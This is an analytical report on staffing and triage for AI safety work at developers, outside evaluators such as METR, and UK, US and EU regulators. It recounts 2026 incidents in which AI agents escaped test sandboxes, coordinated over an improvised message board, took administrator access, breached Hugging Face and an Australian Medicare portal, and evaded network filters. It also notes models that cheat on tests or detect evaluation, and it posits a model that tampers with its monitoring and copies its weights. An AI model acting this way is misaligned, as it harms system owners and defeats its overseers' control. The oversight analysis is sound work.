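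Neither account covers whether anyone below Jain works on all three subjects, who can move a person from biology to cyber when cyber urgently needs help, or how many people are involved. Constantin thinks no single team now has an overall view of the risks. If she is right, Jain has to compare them herself. That may be manageable when one lead needs help, but it will be harder if all three ask on the same day.

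### Departures and dismissals

Johannes Heidecke, who had recently held Jain's title, left in 2026, as did the company's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar. Then, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

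Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a statement in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, and gave no details. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also wrote that Wang had once accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it to an executive.

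OpenAI gives a different reason. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints in full, the company says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no further details. Employers often have good reasons to keep such details private, but without them outsiders cannot judge who is right.

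It is also impossible to say how large a loss three people are without knowing how many OpenAI has. Their knowledge is a clearer loss. A replacement for Korbak can read the logs of the breach, but will need time to learn what METR has already asked and which questions the company never answered. The three also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, outside reviews will take longer, because reviewers depend on employees to explain the internal data.

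The researchers' worst fear was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. That has not happened so far, and METR was one of the four organisations that signed agreements with the company in November.

An Anthropic researcher also resigned over safety, with dire warnings about where the technology was heading. KJZZ reports that the Hugging Face breach contributed to the decision.

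### What limits outside evaluators

Outside evaluators complain more about short testing periods and caps on model use than about their own headcount. Caps matter especially when the behaviour they are looking for is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 run out of 500. A tester capped at 100 runs has an 18 percent chance of seeing it at least once, while a tester with 1,500 runs has a 95 percent chance. A developer could therefore invite outside testing in good faith but, if the cap is low, learn very little from a clean result.

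Each run also takes more work to interpret than before. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and can detect when they are being tested. Evaluators then have to work out whether a model behaved well because it is safe or because it detected the test.

Test material is also expensive. A benchmark of 40 unpublished software vulnerabilities would cost $2 million to $4 million at the prices Chris Canal of EquiStamp quoted, and each vulnerability would lose much of its value as a test once somebody published it. One leading AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new vulnerabilities instead. This would save the evaluator money, but the model would be probing systems without their owners' consent. That was a strange suggestion to make in the same summer as the Hugging Face breach.

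Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should start during training because a misaligned model could do harm long before its release. The Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal evaluation, is good evidence for his view. But his proposal would replace a few hectic days of testing before each launch with months of work, so evaluators would need more staff or would have to work with fewer companies.

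### What one thorough review costs

The best measure of the staff time a thorough review takes is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Mother Jones reports that four researchers spent 11 weeks on it, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the dates as 12 August to 29 October. If all four worked full time, the study took 44 person-weeks, not counting the time of Anthropic's staff, who gave interviews, supplied data on training, compute and unreleased models, and decided what to redact.

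METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and Infobae gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. In a second document from the same work, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

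That disagreement affects when the company should start work on stronger safeguards. An evaluator with three days and a capped connection would have had little chance of finding the disagreement, because METR relied on a private version of the Risk Report and a lot of other internal data.

The 44 person-weeks covered one capability concern at one company. If a review of misuse or security takes as much work, then reviewing all three groups of risk at three developers twice a year would need 792 person-weeks, or 18 people working on nothing else for 44 weeks a year. Developers could easily pay 18 salaries, but it would be much harder to find 18 people who have the skills and whom the public would regard as independent.

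METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposes periodic assessments of the risk that people lose control of each company's AI systems, which METR would combine into an assessment of the whole industry. METR's *Featured Research* lists five projects with companies that it published between March and August 2026. One of them, the Hugging Face investigation, came out on 26 August, two weeks after the Anthropic study began, so METR too had urgent work at two developers at once.

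Other evaluators can't easily build on the Anthropic study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who defends the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His worry is reasonable, but an evaluator who doubts the result would have to get the same access and repeat much of the work.

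Anthropic has since made a longer arrangement, which McCandlish describes as separate from the study. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees workspace and company equipment. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also save staff time, because a second evaluator could rerun a test instead of spending weeks on a new investigation.

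METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. The companies therefore don't fund METR's salaries, but METR still depends on them for compute.

Developers also compete with evaluators for staff. During the study, one of METR's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed the offer, and under its updated policy a researcher in that position would have to withdraw, which could remove a quarter of a four-person review team halfway through a study.

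## Staff and priorities in government bodies

Government bodies recruit from the same small group of specialists as developers and outside evaluators, and usually pay less. Unlike METR, some of them can order a company to hand over information, but the staff and the legal powers are mostly in different bodies. The UK AI Security Institute has around 100 technical staff and no power to compel anyone. The European Commission's AI Office can fine a developer or restrict its model, but has about 40 people working on AI safety. The American centre has very little money and can't compel anyone either.

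### The UK institute

The AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Its budget is about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. If that were spread over three years, for example, it would add £40 million a year, or about 60 percent.

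The institute will have to use this money to hire staff. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. It has advertised for researchers and engineers in its misuse, control and alignment teams, and in August 2026 it advertised for a Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems. It does not seem to publish its total number of vacancies.

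In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, reprinted in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025), the government also removed bias, copyright and freedom of speech from the institute's remit, and by July the institute was looking for experts on the criminal use of AI.

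The government prioritised explicitly, by naming the work that would stop. Few people can test whether a model would help someone make bioweapons, and Britain has other regulators for discrimination and data protection. But the harms the government dropped are already happening, and those regulators may not have the staff or technical knowledge to deal with them. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, was among those who objected.

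In a letter about the AI Security Institute's change of name, the minister at DSIT, the science department then responsible for the institute, wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from criminals and spies. The institute divides its technical work between misuse and loss of control, according to its paper *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. One team studies safeguards against misuse, including attacks on models whose weights anyone can download. The alignment team and the control team work on loss of control. The control team designs measures that should hold even if a model tries to get round them.

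The institute funds alignment because it expects control measures to become unreliable once models are too capable for human auditors to follow. It also suggests measuring how accurately people can audit suspicious behaviour when short of time, which would be useful to any team with several incidents in the same week.

The institute depends on developers for access, and its researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained. Once it has access, it can work quickly. It released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, and its testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. But TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with the UK testers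 until American testers had finished. By 12 October the institute was testing again, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models. This is the clearest documented delay in the institute's work, and more staff would not have shortened it.

Public accounts don't describe the institute skipping a test for lack of staff. The new government disbanded DSIT in July, which could have slowed the institute down. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned in Computer Weekly that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of leading models. It doesn't seem to have stopped the institute from testing in October or writing to the Prime Minister in November. In that letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the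 institute said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The institute's workload is growing too. Under plans in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, offer its expertise to other countries, and help companies with independent evaluations. This work would probably fall to the senior researchers who already run the tests. When the government changed the institute's priorities in 2025, it dropped some topics, but this time it seems to have only added tasks.

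### The American centre and a plan to enlarge it

The US government has twice renamed its testing body, originally the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. A current headcount is harder to find, but at an invented cost of $250,000 per employee, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for compute.

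The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the centre's parent agency has been standing in since. In October the White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that politicians could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

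The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter, dated 26 June, about reports of an order to stop publishing the centre's tests of leading models. The centre may not have stopped immediately, because its parent agency, NIST, lists an assessment of a Chinese model published on 16 June. Unpublished tests can still help the developer concerned, but other evaluators may have to repeat them. The documented problems are in the centre's leadership and in what it is allowed to publish, and public reports don't show whether it has turned down tests for lack of staff.

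The centre's priorities are wider than safety. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas:

- spreading the use of AI through the American economy
- shaping international conditions so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

This list doesn't include escape from human control as a separate area, although the centre has published research on models that cheat in tests. Because the budget is so small, each person assigned to promote adoption noticeably reduces the staff available for testing.

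The most detailed plan for a larger centre is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. The running cost comes to roughly $0.8 million to $1 million a year for each technical employee, but it also has to cover support staff and very secure computers. The computing cluster could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but protecting it from foreign governments would be expensive. It needs that protection because some tests require a copy of the model's weights.

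The larger centre would have separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research. Its director could warn the president and call emergency meetings of National Security Council committees. The proposal allots 40 to 60 percent of posts to technical research, 25 to 35 percent to security operations, and the rest to policy and support, but none specifically to emergency response. Unless the centre hired separately for emergencies, responding to one would take people away from evaluations and research, and the centre might have nobody free to investigate what had happened.

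The centre now relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The federation suggests only that the government study whether the centre needs stronger powers, such as compulsory access to models or the power to demand evidence after an incident. Congress has focused more on the centre's legal status and funding. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is within the federation's range and about ten times the current budget.

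### The AI Office and its first questions

The AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to test general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which they assess risks that include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

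Counts of safety staff at the European Commission's AI Office differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports 36 people in the evaluation unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The Commission doesn't give the office a simple budget of its own to compare with the UK institute's £66 million.

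The safety unit's 40 people, working 44 weeks a year each, have 1,760 person-weeks. Reviewing three developers twice a year, estimated earlier at 792 person-weeks, would take 45 percent of that time, and the rest would have to cover all other developers and incident reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a think tank, for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

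Recruitment has been slow. In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and well over 100 responsibilities, and planned to hire 35 more people by the end of the year. That would have brought the total to about 160, so Virkkunen's later figure suggests that the office missed its target or that people left. The post of lead scientific adviser was still empty in May 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The Commission published the code of practice on 10 July, after its deadline of 2 May, but this delay isn't good evidence of a staff shortage because an official blamed it on requests for a longer consultation.

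The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets:

- Safety and security: the office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, how they protect their models, use outside evaluators, and monitor models after release.
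- Copyright and transparency: the office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined its informal talks on compliance.

The copyright requests went to companies with visible omissions. Anyone can check whether a summary exists, and a lawyer can read most of the replies, but assessing an answer about containment requires someone who understands how a model might escape its controls. The office could therefore handle many paperwork failures using little of its safety unit's time, and reserve that unit for fewer, harder cases. This division seems sensible as long as the office doesn't judge its success by how many requests it closes.

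etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the safety questions followed the summer's escapes from test environments and that the Commission is building secure test environments of its own. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A developer can train or release a new model in six or seven weeks, though that is not a serious delay, and public reports don't show the office missing an enforcement deadline since August.

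The office also keeps getting new work. On 2 December it began sharing responsibility for enforcing a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The public can send it complaints about systems in its remit, and the number of complaints is hard to plan for.

### Risk-based regulation

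Regulators in other fields have long had too few inspectors for the firms they oversee. Many use risk-based regulation. They score each firm or product by how likely it is to fail and how much harm a failure would do, inspect the highest scorers most often, and accept less scrutiny of the rest. British food inspectors, for example, score a business on the food it handles, the people it serves, its hygiene and its management. They visit the riskiest businesses every six months, while the safest may go three years between visits or only fill in a questionnaire.

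Suppose an AI regulator oversees one large developer, one medium-sized developer and 50 small ones:

| Firm | Chance of serious failure in a year | Harm if it fails | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | 2 percent | 1,000 units | 20 |
| Medium developer | 10 percent | 100 units | 10 |
| Each of 50 small developers | 5 percent | 10 units | 0.5 |

The regulator inspects the large developer first, even though it is the least likely to fail, and then the medium one. It may never reach the small firms, although together they account for 25 units of expected harm, more than the large developer does.

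One objection to risk-based regulation is that it neglects many small risks. The usual reply is correct that a visit should go where it does the most good. If an inspection halves a firm's risk, visiting the large developer removes 10 units and visiting a small one removes 0.25. But a regulator also has other tools. If a warning about a common fault cut every small firm's risk by 10 percent, it would remove 2.5 units, ten times as much as one visit to a small firm, and might take no longer. Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, legal scholars who have studied how regulators handle low risks, discuss less resource-intensive tools of this kind, including random inspections and campaigns on a single problem.

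New risks are harder to score because they have no track record. In 2006 Britain's financial regulator let the gap between its full reviews of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, grow to three years. The next year the bank's unusual way of funding itself failed, and customers queued to withdraw their money. A regulator can give unfamiliar risks a high score until it knows more, or reserve some inspections for firms it picks at random. Both are worth doing, but they take time away from known risks, and nobody can calculate exactly how much time to reserve for unknown ones.

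Past scandals can also influence scores. The AI Office asked about containment after models had escaped, which was reasonable because an incident is evidence that a risk is real. But it would be a mistake to keep containment at the top of the list after developers have fixed it, just because people remember the summer of 2026.

Scoring whole firms is of limited use for the most advanced AI because the few leading developers would all score high. Regulators need to score the risks within each firm, but they can only roughly guess how likely many of them are. The EU's AI Act starts with a much simpler test, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. This is easy to check, but it gives regulators little information about whether the model's main danger involves biology, hacking or poor containment.

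### What happens to an incident report

Incident reports are supposed to correct such guesses. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires incident reporting, and the code of practice adds deadlines for developers that sign it.

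| Law | Who receives the report | Developer's deadline | What the authorities can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Review the report and pass it to other parts of government; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Publish yearly findings; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
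| European Union | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Demand information, test the model, require fixes, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer |

Suppose a developer finds on 1 March 2027 that one of its models has tampered with the company's monitoring and copied its own weights to an outside server. If all three laws cover the case, reports would be due to New York by 4 March, the AI Office by 6 March and California by 16 March. The company's few experts on the incident would have to help write three reports while still trying to find the copy.

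It can also be hard to tell whether a law covers an incident. California requires a report of stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It also requires one when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so lawyers could dispute whether the law covers it. A developer that waits for an answer may use up most of the 15 days it has to report.

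California's Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report, but the law sets no deadline. Neither state law requires a minimum number of staff with the technical knowledge to understand the reports. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary, which should show how many reports it receives but may not show how quickly anyone acted on them.

In Europe the report goes to people who can act on it, but the AI Act doesn't say how soon the AI Office must respond. Once the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems (such as those used in hiring or medical devices) apply, national authorities will have seven days from a report of a serious incident to take appropriate measures. Lawmakers could give the AI Office a similar deadline, but if the office couldn't meet it with 40 people, the deadline would only lead to hasty decisions.

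### Whether anyone has a response plan

Critics say that governments require companies to report AI incidents without planning how to respond, and this is largely true of California. Its emergency office knows how to coordinate police, hospitals and power companies after a disaster, but the AI law doesn't let it order a developer to stop a model. The attorney general can penalize companies that break the law, but not a company for an incident it reports on time. Reports can still help, since officials may spot the same fault at two companies and warn a third.

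The criticism is less accurate for the EU, where the AI Office has the power to restrict a model. But the office seems to lack a published procedure for deciding quickly whether to do so, and for dividing its safety unit's staff between two reports that arrive together.

Britain does not yet have a general duty to report serious AI incidents, though the government plans to cover incidents and near misses through changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It has already set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

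The UK government said in October that it needs a new response unit because serious incidents with AI agents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies its existing arrangements were designed for, as Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports. An OpenAI agent had by then got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are helping to work out how to respond to such incidents. If the new unit also recruits from them, it will weaken the two bodies it would rely on to explain what an agent was doing.

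## Case reports: overlapping incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

At OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, the people best able to work out what an agent had done also had to help repair the systems it had reached and test the next model. Both companies moved staff or stopped work between April and September, and for part of that time each was dealing with several incidents at once.

Most of what outsiders know about these months comes from the companies. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and the post on alignment and security that Anthropic published on 31 August. The main sources for late September are two news articles. Mills's *Scoop* (2026), published by Axios, relies on unnamed people, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* partly repeats it.

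| Date in 2026 | What happened or came to light | What staff stopped, moved or restarted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's defences were falling behind | Moved about 150 product engineers and some researchers; stopped most new product features | Anthropic |
| April | Faults in Anthropic's training environments outpaced repairs | Froze changes to the environments for about a month | Anthropic |
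| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | No stop reported | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to the agents' activity | Let the evaluation continue | OpenAI |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents caused an outage in an internal software service | Rebuilt the service and restarted hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because OpenAI did not know | OpenAI |
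| 19 to 25 July | OpenAI received an alert, linked its agents to the breach and disclosed it | Stopped the evaluation, many research runs and the model mainly responsible | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed three incidents | Paused outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Anthropic |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own test of a Claude model | Anthropic began analysing this case too | Anthropic |
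| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra | Paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security rules | OpenAI |
| 18 August | OpenAI described its new safeguards | Had paused some training for two weeks; kept its largest planned run on hold | OpenAI |
| 31 August | Anthropic described its own changes | Had restarted hacking tests and most of the paused training | Anthropic |
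| September | Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, dating from January | Signed an agreement for METR to investigate | Anthropic |
| 20 September | An OpenAI model got round network filters during training | Stopped the run by hand | Tom's Hardware |
| 24 to 26 September | News emerged of a breach of an Australian Medicare site and of other cases | OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Tom's Hardware |

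The busiest period was the six weeks after 19 July. OpenAI was rebuilding its research systems while it assessed Astra, and Anthropic was searching old test records when the UK institute reported another case. That case needed separate work because the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, whereas in Anthropic's other cases somebody had left a connection open by mistake. By September Anthropic had studied three of its other cases in depth but still had to assess the alignment problems in the institute's transcripts.

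METR was already busy with both companies in August. It then took on another eight weeks of work under its new agreement with Anthropic, which the two sides could extend.

### Anthropic moved its engineers before it found the incidents

Anthropic's staff transfer was preparation rather than a response to the summer's incidents. In its post about the changes, Anthropic dates the start of the effort to early April and says that most of its security work came before the July incidents. The security team had noticed that employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls and monitoring could not handle. The company was also adding infrastructure too quickly for a security operation of fixed size to keep up. Some coverage makes the transfer look like a response to the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, for example,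 introduces Anthropic's post as an account of changes made after those actions and includes the transfer of the engineers.

Anthropic put the effort ahead of other work, including research where necessary. Researchers left pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data) and reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which it learns by attempting tasks for rewards) to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. The main tradeoff for the extra security was therefore slower product development and research.

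Anthropic does not list the exit criteria for the reassigned teams, but most teams had met them by early summer, so the transfer probably lasted two or three months. If the 150 engineers stayed ten weeks on average, they contributed 1,500 person-weeks, about 34 times the 44 person-weeks that METR's researchers may have spent studying Anthropic.

Few product engineers could have done METR's work, though, because few know how to find out why a model attacked somebody. They were useful in April because much of the job was ordinary engineering, such as removing unnecessary access to model weights, retiring old configurations and blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters. A company can borrow people from its product teams for this kind of work.

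The preparation also missed problems in evaluations, which Anthropic admits it overlooked, especially those run in outside organisations' environments. It also admits that it usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. The company did not know that one of its models had already broken into outside systems in January, about three months before the effort began.

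The April priorities may still have been right. A thief with the weights of Mythos could do far more damage than any of the incidents did, and nobody outside the company can say whether the new defences stopped a theft. But the staff worked on the risks that the security team could see. By the time Anthropic found its incidents in late July, most of the teams had met their exit criteria. The company says it is redoubling its security work, but it hasn't said whether it called any of those engineers back.

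In April, Anthropic had a second large repair job in addition to its queue of faulty training environments. Staff found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. For about a month, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments in use. Its environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying system, while each environment's owners tested and repaired it.

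Staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and put each one back only after fixing it. Having the owners do this work was efficient because they already understood the environments and couldn't make ordinary changes during the freeze.

### Three warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had three chances to recognize the danger before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, which also led responders to the message board. On 5 July, responders to the outage found that agents had gained administrator access to the software service. They took the service offline that day and fixed several weaknesses. The hacking tests restarted on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

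According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand the importance of the agents' communication. They apparently dealt with the compromised service without finding out why several agents had worked together to compromise it. The security work was done in two days, but the alignment work seems to have waited until after the breach.

The evidence that a staff shortage caused this is weak. Somebody at OpenAI already knew each of the important facts, so sharing them might have helped more than hiring more people. OpenAI has not said how busy the on-call staff were on 27 June or what else they were handling. They may have been overloaded, or they may have misjudged an unfamiliar kind of incident.

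Outsiders have not settled the matter either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore covers what the agents did during the breach but not the staff decisions of May and June, which are more relevant to a study of triage.

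OpenAI is now adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident response plan. The procedure will set out how severe a warning must be before staff escalate it and which teams must take part. OpenAI says such incidents can need people from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of training). Involving all four groups from the start would take more staff time per incident but make an incomplete investigation less likely.

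### What OpenAI stopped, and what it restarted first

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders contained the immediate damage by removing 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabling 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The company then mobilised what it calls a "whole-of-company response", with teams from different functions reporting regularly to executives. This description is less specific than Anthropic's account, and the two responses are hard to compare without a count of the people involved.

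Shutting down the models responsible took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of research models had stopped, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after linking its agents to the breach, the company found and shut down one more version from the family. Carrying out a stop takes longer than ordering one because staff have to find everything that is running. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations of a given type across the company.

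The broader pause covered the use of leading models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI restored a restricted way of running code fairly soon, then reviewed each workload (a training run, evaluation or other computing job). Some could resume at once under the new controls, while others needed changes first. On 18 August a significant number were still waiting to move into more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment workloads first.

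Suppose 100 workloads are waiting, 20 of them for safety, and staff can move ten a week. If staff move them in random order, both kinds move in week 5.5 on average. If staff move the safety workloads first, those move in week 1.5 on average and the rest in week 6.5. The safety workloads move four weeks earlier and the others only one week later, because the delay is spread over four times as many workloads.

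Moving safety work first could also shorten everyone's wait, because a general pause stops the experiments that would show whether it is safe to lift the pause. But this order gives researchers an incentive to call their work safety work, and a test of how well a model finds software flaws could reasonably go in either group. OpenAI has not published how it classified workloads or which safety work came first.

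OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while staff used smaller runs to check how the models behaved. OpenAI attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and the evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Yet the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

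Both explanations can be true, since better isolation and monitoring help with both problems. Shared work like this can reduce the total staff time needed. If two risks each need 20 person-weeks of work and half of that work is the same, they need 30 person-weeks together, not 40. A company that planned for each risk separately might miss this overlap and ask for more staff than it needs.

The new monitoring also uses computing power for as long as it runs, and OpenAI estimates the amount at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored model activity uses. The response seems to have taken some resources away from research. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) quotes Michael Dalton, an OpenAI infrastructure and security engineer, as saying the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The article adds that the compute for investigating the breach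 may have come from the existing research budget.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI's system pages the safety, security and research teams about its most severe alerts, which they must clear within 30 minutes. The company has a separate target for the step before, aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity.

Staff who can't clear a severe alert in time should now pause the activity, which reverses the default of 27 June. Anthropic is making a similar change by tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer. Both companies have decided to tolerate more unnecessary stops. That seems right for rare, severe alerts, but if false alarms often page three teams at night, the teams will probably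 start to take the system less seriously.

In the incident of 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic "kill switch" failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware. If the alert was of the most severe kind, the deadline for clearing it passed about 45 minutes after the activity began, so engineers stopped the run about two hours late.

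The alert was fast, so having more people watch for alerts would not have helped. OpenAI needed a working switch, or someone on call who could stop the run quickly without it. A safety drill, which the company had given a lower priority in 2025, might have found the fault on a quieter day if staff had actually pulled the switch.

### How long the Medicare agency waited

OpenAI's agents also got into a Medicare statistics portal operated by Services Australia, which delivers the country's health and social payments. They reached both public and non-public files. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency. The 84 days seem to run from the breach itself rather than from when OpenAI learned of it.

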